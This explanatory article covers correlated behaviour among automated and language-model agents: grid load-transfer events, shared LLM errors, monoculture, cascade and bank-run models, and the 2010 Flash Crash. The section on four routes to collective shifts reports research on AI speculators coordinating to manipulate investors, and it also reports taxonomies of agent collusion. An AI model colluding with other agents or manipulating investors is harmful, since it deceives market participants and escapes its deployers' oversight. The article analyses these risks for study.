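# Rapid collective behaviour among automated agents and what it means for stability

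## What does it mean for automated agents to shift behaviour together?

An automated agent is a system that observes its surroundings, decides and acts without a person approving each step. Examples include trading programs and the controllers that run warehouses and backup power supplies. A growing number of agents use a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, to make decisions. Many agents share models or data, monitor the same prices or sensors, or respond to one another, so large numbers of them can change behaviour together within seconds. Researchers in finance, engineering, AI safety and military affairs study how this happens and whether the surrounding market, grid or other system keeps working when it does. The topic does not include the replacement of workers by machines.

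In a recent case on the electricity grid, a fault occurred at 07:56 on 22 July 2026 on a 230-kilovolt transmission line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest collection of data centres. Equipment inside those data centres detected the disturbance and switched the buildings to backup power without anyone requesting it, which removed about 3,800 megawatts of demand from the grid. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, called it the largest such transfer that PJM Interconnection, the grid's operator, had experienced. Total demand on PJM's system fell in two waves from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Sensors detected voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago, as McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*.

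A backup controller, among the simplest automated agents, measures voltage, compares the reading with a setting and switches. A language-model agent, whose decisions come from an LLM, can do far more. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes such an agent as a model plus software that runs it in a loop of planning a step towards the goal, acting and observing the outcome. Further software supplies tools and memory.

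A collective shift is a change in the behaviour of many agents at nearly the same time, large enough to change the system they share. If a thousand chatbots picked up the same turn of phrase one afternoon, that would not be a collective shift, because nothing they share would have changed. The term also refers to what agents do, not what they conclude. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) distinguishes an agent's recommendation from the trade that reaches the market after approval rules and limits are applied. Ten thousand agents may all recommend selling, but if most of them must wait for a signature, the sales will not all reach the market at once.

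Systemic stability is the ability of a whole system to keep working and to recover after a shock. A collective shift can happen without destroying it. For example, in July 2026 the grid operator PJM recorded large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability.

### Four routes to the same outcome

The simplest reason for agents to move together is a common cause. They run the same model, learned from the same data or follow the same instructions, and one event therefore produces one response in all of them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of competing firms whose agents, built on similar models and overlapping data, converge on similar strategies without collaborating. (It contrasts this with human beings, whose correlated behaviour it calls always intentional. That is too strong. Depositors in a bank run each intend to rescue their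 own money, and few of them intend a run.)

Agents can also affect one another through a shared environment. If one trading program sells and the price falls, another program with a rule to sell on falling prices will sell too. Neither program needs information about the other, because the second responds to the price.

Influence between agents is more direct. An agent's choice depends on what it observes other agents choosing or on messages they send. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a population of agents that came to agree on one of two meaningless options, although there was no reward for agreeing.

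In deliberate coordination, agents sustain a joint strategy because it benefits them. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research on how AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when prices fall. The strategy is deliberate in the sense that each agent's part makes sense only given the others' parts, whether or not a person ordered the coordination.

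One way to tell these routes apart is to ask whether the agents would still have moved together if none had been affected by the others' actions. If so, the cause was common to them all. The grid case looks like this. A similar but smaller event struck the eastern US grid on 10 July 2024, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, investigated. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traced every dip in voltage to the faulty line and to automatic attempts to put it back into service, not to data centres disconnecting. Coupling could have begun only afterwards, when the loss of demand raised voltage and frequency for everyone still connected. If other equipment had been set to disconnect at those levels, the first shift might have led to a second.

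These routes can operate together, and the outcome alone often does not show which one was at work. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) warns that correlated behaviour across institutions may be strategic even when it looks like a mechanical result of shared inputs, and that harmful coordination can arise among agents that no one told to coordinate. The remedy therefore depends on the route. Greater variety among models might weaken a common cause, but it would do little against speculators that profit from a joint plan. A compulsory delay before each trade can slow a loop that runs through prices, but it does not change what leads identical agents to choose the same trade.

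### How fast is rapid?

A shift is rapid when it finishes before the people responsible can notice it, understand it and act, so the threshold is not a fixed number of seconds.

NERC's published timings for the 2024 grid event show the difference. A lightning arrestor failed on a transmission line. Automatic equipment tried several times to re-energise the line, and each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage. Many data centres were set to switch to backup power after a certain number of dips, typically three within a minute, and to stay on it until someone reconnected them by hand.

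| Time on 10 July 2024 | Since the first dip | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19:00:23.4 | 0 seconds | First dip, lasting 42 milliseconds |
| 19:00:23.9 | 0.5 seconds | Second dip |
| 19:00:39.2 | 16 seconds | Third dip; about 1,260 megawatts of demand leaves |
| 19:01:45.0 | 82 seconds | Sixth and last dip |
| About 19:04 to 19:05 | About 4 minutes | Grid frequency settles at its normal 60 hertz |
| Later that night | Hours | The 1,260 megawatts returns |

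Grid operators had about 16 seconds between the first dip and the largest loss. To prevent that loss, they would have had to recognise a pattern of dips each shorter than a tenth of a second, know about a counting rule inside their customers' buildings, and stop the line from trying to reconnect. They had not anticipated the loss and could only respond afterwards, by taking equipment out of service to bring the voltage back down. The response was similar in 2026. The energy writer Brandon Owens recounts that the local utility, Dominion Energy, said its operators had restored normal conditions within minutes.

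It took people far longer to understand the event than it took the automated agents to act. NERC published its review in January 2025, six months after the event. Wharton lists another event of the same type in February 2025, and the much larger one followed in July 2026.

People can fail to notice, understand or act on a collective shift for different reasons. Reid and colleagues point out that a pattern across many agents may be invisible to every firm involved, because each firm monitors only its own agents. The records that would explain the pattern may be split across several organisations. And once an agent has committed its owner to a transaction with another organisation, the owner cannot reverse it alone, and any recourse depends on slower human or legal processes. Measured against how quickly people can respond, a shift that takes a day can be rapid if the people in charge need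 two days to assemble the facts.

Requiring a person to approve every action would slow agents down to human pace and remove most of their value. In a June 2026 speech, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on such approval for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic" (reported in Seers, 2026). Competition also discourages human approval. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe that rivalry among traders favours programs much faster than their human overseers, and they cite the 2010 flash crash in US shares as the best-known example of what can happen as a result.

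### Correct parts, bad sum

In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine commentary, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes that "no individual setting was wrong" in the July event, a point that applies well beyond electricity. Switching to a battery does a data centre almost no harm, but a sudden loss of power to its servers does a great deal, so every owner has good reason to make the equipment switch early. Savalia adds that the industry copied its reference designs from campus to campus, so the equipment switched early everywhere at once.

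The harm comes from many units leaving the grid at once. A large backup unit of the kind that NERC describes carries 2 to 5 megawatts, at most 0.005 per cent of the demand on PJM's system that morning, so one unit leaving is of no consequence. An inspector could test each unit in Virginia separately and find that it did exactly what its owner wanted, yet learn nothing about the risk of 3,800 megawatts leaving together. Engineers who protect transmission lines deal with this problem by staggering their devices, so that the one nearest a fault acts first and the rest wait. Nobody had staggered the data centres because no one was responsible for all of them.

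The units' design is arguably partly at fault, since a good designer would have considered the neighbours, and Savalia wants the industry to change its settings. But an owner who makes that change alone lets disturbances reach further into the building and sometimes has to pay for new equipment, while the change steadies the grid by only a few megawatts. It is worthwhile only if most owners make it, which requires a rule or an agreement.

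The same gap exists for agents built on language models. Developers usually ask whether one deployed model does better than what it replaces. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) argues that safety also depends on how deployed models behave together, which testing one model cannot show.

Moving together can do good or harm. Suppose a drug company truthfully announces that its main product has failed a trial, which makes its shares worth less. If hundreds of trading programs sell within a second, the price drops to its new level almost immediately, and a person who buys that afternoon does not overpay. With slower programs, the price would have stayed wrong for longer. If the announcement is forged, the first second of trading looks the same, but the programs have moved the price away from what the shares are worth. Even when the news is real, selling can go too far if programs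 start reacting to the falling price instead of the news.

Data centres offer a parallel. A grid operator short of power would welcome several thousand megawatts of data-centre demand switching to backup supplies, provided it had asked for the switch and knew when the demand would return. The data centres would use the same switches and batteries that caused the trouble in July. Power Magazine notes that US regulators have told six grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large customers, including terms for those willing to cut their demand.

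### Destabilising dynamics

Researchers who study AI agents have a name for the harmful cases. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into three kinds according to what the agents want. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation where people do not want it, as between competing sellers. Behind these failures the taxonomy places seven risk factors:

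- information that some agents have and others lack
- network effects, where small changes in the agents or their connections transform the behaviour of the group
- selection pressures, which favour undesirable traits during training or use
- destabilising dynamics
- difficulty in making credible commitments and establishing trust
- emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that belong to the group and to none of its members
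- security weaknesses that arise from having many agents

Collective shifts can fall under several items on this list. Similar models that fail in the same way fall under network effects, and a deliberate joint strategy may count as collusion. Shifts that occur because agents react to one another through prices or sensors fall mainly under destabilising dynamics, which Hammond and colleagues describe as the feedback loops and unpredictability of systems that adapt to one another.

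A group of agents can be treated as a dynamical system, which is a set of variables together with rules for how they change over time. If the agents' strategies are fixed, the variables are their actions and the state of the environment. If the agents learn, their strategies become variables too. Such a system may never settle into the kind of equilibrium that game theorists often look for. A feedback loop can dampen a disturbance or amplify it. Agents can also keep reacting to one another in a repeating cycle. For example, Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, reliably finds the best policy for a single agent under modest conditions, but may cycle endlessly when several agents with partly opposed goals use it. Some systems are chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different outcome. Others abruptly begin to behave differently after a small outside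 change, such as the arrival of a few new agents.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to deployed agents. Hammond and colleagues mostly surveyed work that used small, abstract games and simple learning algorithms, and in 2025 they knew of no chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems.

Reid and colleagues use the same term more narrowly, for cases in which many agents, each deciding independently, act the same way at once and so disrupt the market or other environment they share. A chaotic market in which no two agents did the same thing would fit the older definition but not this one. The narrower definition is closer to that of a collective shift, but it also requires harm.

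Reid and colleagues give the example of a market for insurance or household energy in which software agents shop on behalf of customers. When a seller trims its price, a large share of the agents switch to it at once, and the surge in demand leads it to raise its price. The agents then all leave for the next-cheapest seller, which raises its price in turn, and the cycle repeats. At each step, every agent has found its customer the best deal available. Reid and colleagues associate this failure with settings where several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. They assign the remedies mostly to whoever runs the shared marketplace, because no single participant can see the whole system.

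The shopping example is hypothetical, but the departure of the data centres did happen. The Gradient Institute consulted businesses in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting their agents to one another. That is only limited reassurance, because shopping agents can shift together without being connected if they read the same list of prices.

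## Why can agents that never communicate act as one?

Ordinarily, some traders overvalue a share and others undervalue it, so their orders largely cancel and the price barely moves. This happens without coordination because the traders make different mistakes. When their mistakes tend in the same direction, their orders add up instead, and a short calculation shows how much less they cancel.

### What averaging cannot remove

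Suppose that N agents each make errors with variance σ². (Variance measures spread: it is the average squared distance from the mean.) Let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their total error consists of N individual variances of σ² each, plus N(N − 1) terms for the pairs, which average ρσ². Dividing the total error by N divides its variance by N²:

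variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

As N grows, (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero but ρ stays where it is. A floor of ρσ² remains however many agents join.

To see what a correlated crowd is worth, compare it with n independent agents, whose average error has variance σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the effective number of independent agents:

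n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The effective number of independent agents, n, equals the actual number when the agents are uncorrelated and falls to 1 when they are identical. For a very large crowd, n approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between agents. At ρ = 0.48, ten agents are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones and a thousand to 2.1.

The value 0.48 comes from an experiment in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. Seven language models chose trades in 64 hypothetical scenarios, and the researchers subtracted the part of each choice explained by the gap between price and fair value. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 for a crowd of any size, a ratio of about 0.48. The researchers averaged five answers per scenario, which reduces random variation, so single decisions would probably correlate less.

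The formula covers only errors that vary from one occasion to the next. If every agent also overprices every share by 5 per cent, that error has no variance, and averaging does not reduce it.

### How alike are language models?

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ran a betting market among ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Each question paired a true answer with a false one, the copies bet in turn, and the market price served as the group's forecast. Their errors correlated at 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single copy alone 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Forty copies did no better than five. The copies could see the current price before betting, but this was not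 the main reason they agreed. When copies of four small models answered alone, errors still correlated at 0.68 on average between two copies of the same model, compared with 0.40 between two different models.

Larger models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and checked their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. If the models had kept the same individual error rates but made their mistakes independently, the majority vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

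Forecasts of real events gave an even higher figure. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison is loose, because an event that nobody foresaw makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the human range comes from different questions.

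| Agents compared | Average correlation | Worth in independent agents | Ceiling for any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one small model, betting | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Small models of different families, answering alone (calculated for ten) | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Nine judges from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Three companies' models, forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
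| Seven models, choosing trades | 0.48 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Pairs from the same company agreed slightly more often, but accuracy had a larger effect. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if different companies had built them. The trading scenarios showed the same pattern, with no detectable effect of sharing a supplier, but they covered only 21 pairs of models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered questions of Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. At least one of its fifteen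 models was right on nearly every question, but a vote among them scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

Some models' errors are only weakly correlated. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that errors correlated at 0.90 across 62 tasks within a group of eight models, but at only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. Spiro's figure for older members of those two families was 0.74. The correlation evidently depends on the task as well as the models, so measurements on test questions are only indirect evidence of how correlated agents' sell orders would be.

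An average over pairs can also hide how often every agent fails at once, which matters most for a collective shift. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The observed figure comes from 17 problems out of 330, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But because joint failures were more common than predicted, the effective number may make a group of agents look safer than it is.

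### Where the likeness comes from

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two copies that receive the same question make separate draws. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which small models gave rough estimates of quantities. The copies' deviations from the average answer to each question in a given run were almost completely uncorrelated, as separate draws should be. Yet their total errors, measured from the correct answers, correlated at between 0.73 and 0.91, because the average answer was itself wrong and every copy shared that error.

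*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* splits the variance of an agent's error into a part common to its model family, a part common to everyone in the same environment, and a part unique to that agent. If, for illustration, these make up 30, 30 and 40 per cent, the errors of two agents from the same family have a correlation of 0.6, and a large crowd of such agents is equivalent to 1.7 independent agents. If every agent came from a different family, they would still share the environment's part, so the correlation would fall only to 0.3 and the crowd would be equivalent to 3.3 independent agents.

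Agents can act alike partly because they are built on the same family of base models. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined fifteen published designs for trading agents and found that twelve used the same family. Training can add to the similarity. Begin and colleagues compared versions of a model before and after preference tuning, a late stage in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people or a scoring system preferred. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. They suggest that tuning concentrates a model's answers on a narrow range, so that separate draws tend to match. They tested no larger models, and their questions focus on popular misconceptions, which may inflate the correlations. The choice of questions is less likely to explain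 the increase after tuning, since both versions answered the same ones.

Even models from different families have some training data in common, because their developers all train on large portions of the public internet. Spiro suggests this overlap as one cause of the agreement between companies' models but did not test it.

Prompts can make agents' answers more alike or less alike. In the estimation experiment, copies given the same version of the prompt also shared some of its effect on their answers. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, and the correlation between them fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Even at the lower correlation, the ten agents were worth only about two independent ones.

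Agents can also act as one because they share data feeds. Wang and Saxena observe that amateurs who build trading agents without writing code converge on a few free sources, so one false item can reach many agents at once. Large firms also share data sources. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, point out that vendors such as Bloomberg and S&P Global supply the same standardised data to many institutions, and that regulation also imposes common data requirements.

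Shared risk rules can synchronise agents that disagree about everything else. In the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, most of the environment's contribution to the agents' similar behaviour arose because they all began with the same holdings. They therefore reached their limits on cash and shares at similar times, whatever model they used. Firms face a similar situation when they must all cut their positions once the same measure of volatility passes the same level.

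### When everyone adopts the best algorithm

When many decision-makers use the same algorithm, researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the planting of a single crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the theory in 2021. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), they found that welfare can fall when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it beats every alternative available to each of them, because their errors then coincide.

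In a simplified case, ten firms each use a method that fails 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A vendor then offers them all a single method that fails 4 per cent of the time. Every firm gains by switching, and the expected number of failures drops. But because they now share a method, all ten fail together once in 25 occasions, compared with about once in ten trillion before.

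Kim and colleagues looked for the effect in a simulation of hiring. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the firms had ranked at random. Some of this agreement is justified, since twenty good judges would also agree on who cannot do the job, but the measurements of shared errors suggest that some of it comes from models making the same mistakes.

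The theory has critics. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against arguing from a quick analogy with crop failure and concludes that the usual objections to monoculture in hiring, lending and criminal justice either fail or are not decisive. It grants that several equally good algorithms give more information than one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the welfare that a hiring market can lose and finds no grave risk. These conclusions are reasonable for hiring but do not carry over easily to stock markets, because one agent's sale lowers the price that the next agent sees, whereas one firm's rejection does not make an applicant a worse hire for the next firm.

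How the environment responds can matter more than how similar the agents are. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* describes a simulated freight market in which language models showed extreme agreement on the first day. Whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions rather than the mix of models. A carrier that raises its price as it fills up gives customers a reason to go elsewhere, whereas a falling share price gives any agent with a rule to limit its losses a reason to sell.

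### How a small fall becomes a large one

Suppose that each 1 per cent fall in a price triggers enough selling to push it down a further k per cent. That further fall triggers more selling, which takes off another k² per cent, and so on. The total fall, S, is 1 + k + k² + k³ and onwards. Multiplying S by k gives the same series without its first term, so kS = S − 1, and therefore, for any k below 1:

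total fall = 1/(1 − k) per cent

The total fall is 2 per cent at k = 0.5, 10 per cent at k = 0.9 and 20 per cent at k = 0.95. At k = 1 every round adds another 1 per cent and the sum has no limit, so something outside the loop has to stop the fall, such as buyers attracted by the low price, sellers running out of assets to sell, or an exchange halting trading. A market can look stable for a long time while k slowly rises, because an increase from 0.1 to 0.2 barely changes the total fall, while an increase from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it.

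The value of k is the amount of selling that a 1 per cent fall triggers, multiplied by how far each unit of selling moves the price. Correlation between agents affects the amount of selling. A 1 per cent fall triggers only a few agents if their loss limits are scattered between 1 and 20 per cent, but it triggers all of them if they have copied the same 1 per cent limit.

Liquidity, the ease with which a market absorbs orders, affects how far each sale moves the price. Suppose a 1 per cent fall triggers the sale of a million shares, which in normal conditions pushes the price down by another 0.5 per cent. Then k, the ratio of the second fall to the first, is 0.5. If half the buyers withdraw and the same sale now pushes the price down by 1 per cent, k becomes 1, and a fall that would have stopped at 2 per cent in total has no limit, even though the selling rules are the same. Buyers tend to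 withdraw when prices are dropping fast, so k can rise during the fall.

The formula depends on the number of rounds, not on how long each one lasts. At k = 0.9, about seven rounds produce half the eventual fall. That takes nearly half an hour if each round lasts four minutes, and seven seconds if each lasts one second. In practice, longer gaps between rounds also lower k, because more buyers have time to notice the low price and place orders before the next batch of sales. Wang and Saxena simulated a crash that took 9.2 per cent off a share price without language-model agents. With 400 agents that sold into falls and decided every 240 seconds, the drop was 17.3 per cent. When the agents decided every 60 seconds, it was 35.9 per cent. These two drops correspond to k values of roughly 0.47 and 0.74, although the simulated market does not follow the formula exactly.

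Delay in receiving information has the opposite effect from delay in acting. An agent whose price feed runs a minute late may keep selling in response to a fall that has already ended, and so cause another fall.

### Leaving before the others do

An agent in this loop reacts only to the price. A more sophisticated agent may sell before the price moves because it expects others to sell. Danielsson and Uthemann analyse that case with a global game, a type of model in which many players choose without knowing what the others know or will do.

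Each investor chooses either to stay or to run, which means selling or withdrawing money. Staying costs c. It returns b, which is larger than c, if the financial system survives, and nothing if it does not. Running yields zero either way. The system's resilience is a number θ, and a crisis occurs when the share of investors who run exceeds it. If c is 4, b is 10 and θ is 30 per cent, staying earns 6 when nobody else runs and loses 4 when half of the investors run. An investor who expects enough others to run therefore does better by running too, even if he or she thinks the system is basically sound.

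Where the tipping point lies depends on what investors believe about one another. Each receives a slightly inaccurate private reading of θ and runs if the reading falls below some threshold. An investor whose reading sits exactly on the threshold has no idea whether the others' readings are higher or lower, and so regards every share of runners from none to all as equally likely. The probability that the share stays below θ is then θ itself. The expected payoff from staying is θb − c, which is zero when

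θ* = c/b

With these numbers θ* is 0.4. A system with a resilience of 0.3 therefore collapses, although it would have survived had everyone stayed.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI investors to read the state of the system more precisely. This leaves the threshold θ* unchanged, so crises don't become more likely. But the investors' readings are closer together, so partial runs disappear and crises become more complete. Almost all investors stay when the state is just above θ*, and almost all leave when it is just below.

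If all investors also see a public signal that is precise enough compared with their private readings, the model no longer has a single outcome. At the same level of resilience, investors may all stay or all run, depending on what they expect the others to do. They can use the public signal to guess which will happen. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI agents would lean more heavily on shared information because their data and designs overlap, so a false report could set off a run on a sound system.

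For speed, they assume that an AI investor who tries to run always gets out, while a human succeeds only with probability p. If a fraction μ of investors are AI, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ]

With p = 0.5 and c/b still at 0.4, the threshold is 0.2 when all investors are human, 0.3 when AI replaces half of them, and 0.4 when AI replaces them all. A system with a resilience of 0.25 is safe in the human market, where slow exits protect it, but collapses in the mixed one.

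These results depend on strong assumptions. Every investor is a rational maximiser who has the same costs and rewards as the others and knows how the game works. That may not describe a language-model agent well. Resilience is one fixed number, and no central bank steps in. AI and human investors have the same aims but differ in execution. Danielsson and Uthemann do not estimate c, b, p or μ from data, so the model can show the direction of an effect but not its size.

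Some of their conclusions also go further than the equations. They write that the first to run gets better prices and the last risks bankruptcy, but in the model running pays zero regardless of how many others run or when. The model has no prices, and all investors decide once, at the same time. The model does support the claim that fast AI investors make runs possible in systems that used to be safe. The further claim, that a crisis which once took days could unfold in minutes, rests on reasoning outside the model and on past episodes, chiefly the flash crash of 2010.

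## What happened when automated trading systems all reacted at once?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent in a few minutes and regained nearly all of the loss within half an hour, with no news that could explain either move. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, lost about 1,000 points, its largest fall within a day up to then. The episode became known as the Flash Crash, and the term now covers any very fast fall in market prices that soon mostly reverses.

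The standard account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) wrote with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and released in final form on 30 September 2010. It starts with Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company that the regulators did not name. The company decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Markets were already uneasy that day about economic news from Europe, and there were fewer buyers than usual.

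The company used a program whose only rule was to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. For an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about twenty minutes this time.

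| Eastern time, 6 May 2010 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program begins to sell |
| 2:41 | The steepest part of the fall begins |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain; the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon starts to rise |
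| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about $40 two minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier price |

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that the E-mini fell 5.1 per cent between 2:32 and the pause, then rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. Almost all of the fall came in the last three and a half minutes, so the program had been selling for some time before the price fell sharply.

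At first there were enough buyers for the futures the program was selling. Some were high-frequency traders, firms whose software trades very often and holds what it buys only briefly. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheaper futures in Chicago and sold the matching shares in New York, which spread the selling pressure from one market to the other. High-frequency firms do not want to hold a falling asset for long, so they began to sell their futures, largely to one another, and the same contracts changed hands repeatedly in quick succession.

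This trading gave the selling program a false signal, because its rule used higher volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program's target for the next minute is 4,500. If fast traders double the volume by passing contracts back and forth, the target rises to 9,000, although no new long-term buyer has appeared. The regulators found that the program did speed up in this way while the market was still having trouble absorbing its earlier sales.

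Meanwhile, buyers were leaving the market. Many firms had set their trading software to stop when prices moved too far too fast, so that a person could check whether the data were correct and how much risk the firm was carrying. This precaution is sensible for one firm, but when many firms take it at once, buy orders disappear just when they are needed. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had less than 1 per cent of the buy orders it had held that morning.

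At that point an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds. It was designed to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a chosen level. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopened with an auction, and the price began to recover.

Individual shares had no such common pause, and some kept falling while the E-mini rose. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, says the New York Stock Exchange briefly slowed trading in shares such as Accenture and Procter & Gamble. Orders then went to other trading venues, where there were possibly fewer buyers. For some sell orders, the only bids available were one-cent placeholders, which dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300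 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled these trades.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010) objected to the regulators' account within a day, noting that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales, and it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly, but its figures fit the regulators' finding that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause.

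However, a share of total volume is a poor measure of pressure when much of that volume is the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The gap between long-term selling and long-term buying is a better measure. The version of Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' study published in 2017 used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. While prices fell, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. That difference is close to the number the one program sold. The high-frequency firms and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, so the order was far larger than they were used to holding. Arbitrageurs and similar traders bought most of the rest.

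Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained the seller's trading data and found that about half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price. This considerably weakens the argument, made by the market-data firm Nanex, that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, and so could not have pushed the price down.

The records also settled part of the argument about high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues identified sixteen accounts that traded far more often than any other intermediary. They compared second-by-second changes in these accounts' holdings with changes in price, both during the crash and over the three days before it. The relationship hardly changed as prices fell. The firms sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as the price dropped further, but they always managed their holdings with quick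 sales like these. In a 2014 revision, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The published paper, however, draws no causal conclusion from the comparison, because trades and prices affect each other.

In April 2015 the US government accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash. He had used a program to place very large sell orders a few steps above the current price, move them whenever the price approached, and cancel them before anyone could accept. This practice, called spoofing, creates a false impression that many people want to sell. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on 6 May 2010. At their peak, these orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell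 orders in the E-mini. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and admitted in a civil settlement that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders.

Sarao's admission does not establish that he caused the crash. His program's orders were out of the market by 2:40, just before the steepest fall began. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined millisecond records of the orders waiting in the E-mini market. They found that imbalances between buy and sell orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices. They judged it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash and thought the large sale in an already nervous market was enough to explain it. Because trading firms keep their programs' designs secret, the researchers could not rule out that some programs responded to those distant orders by withdrawing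 from the market.

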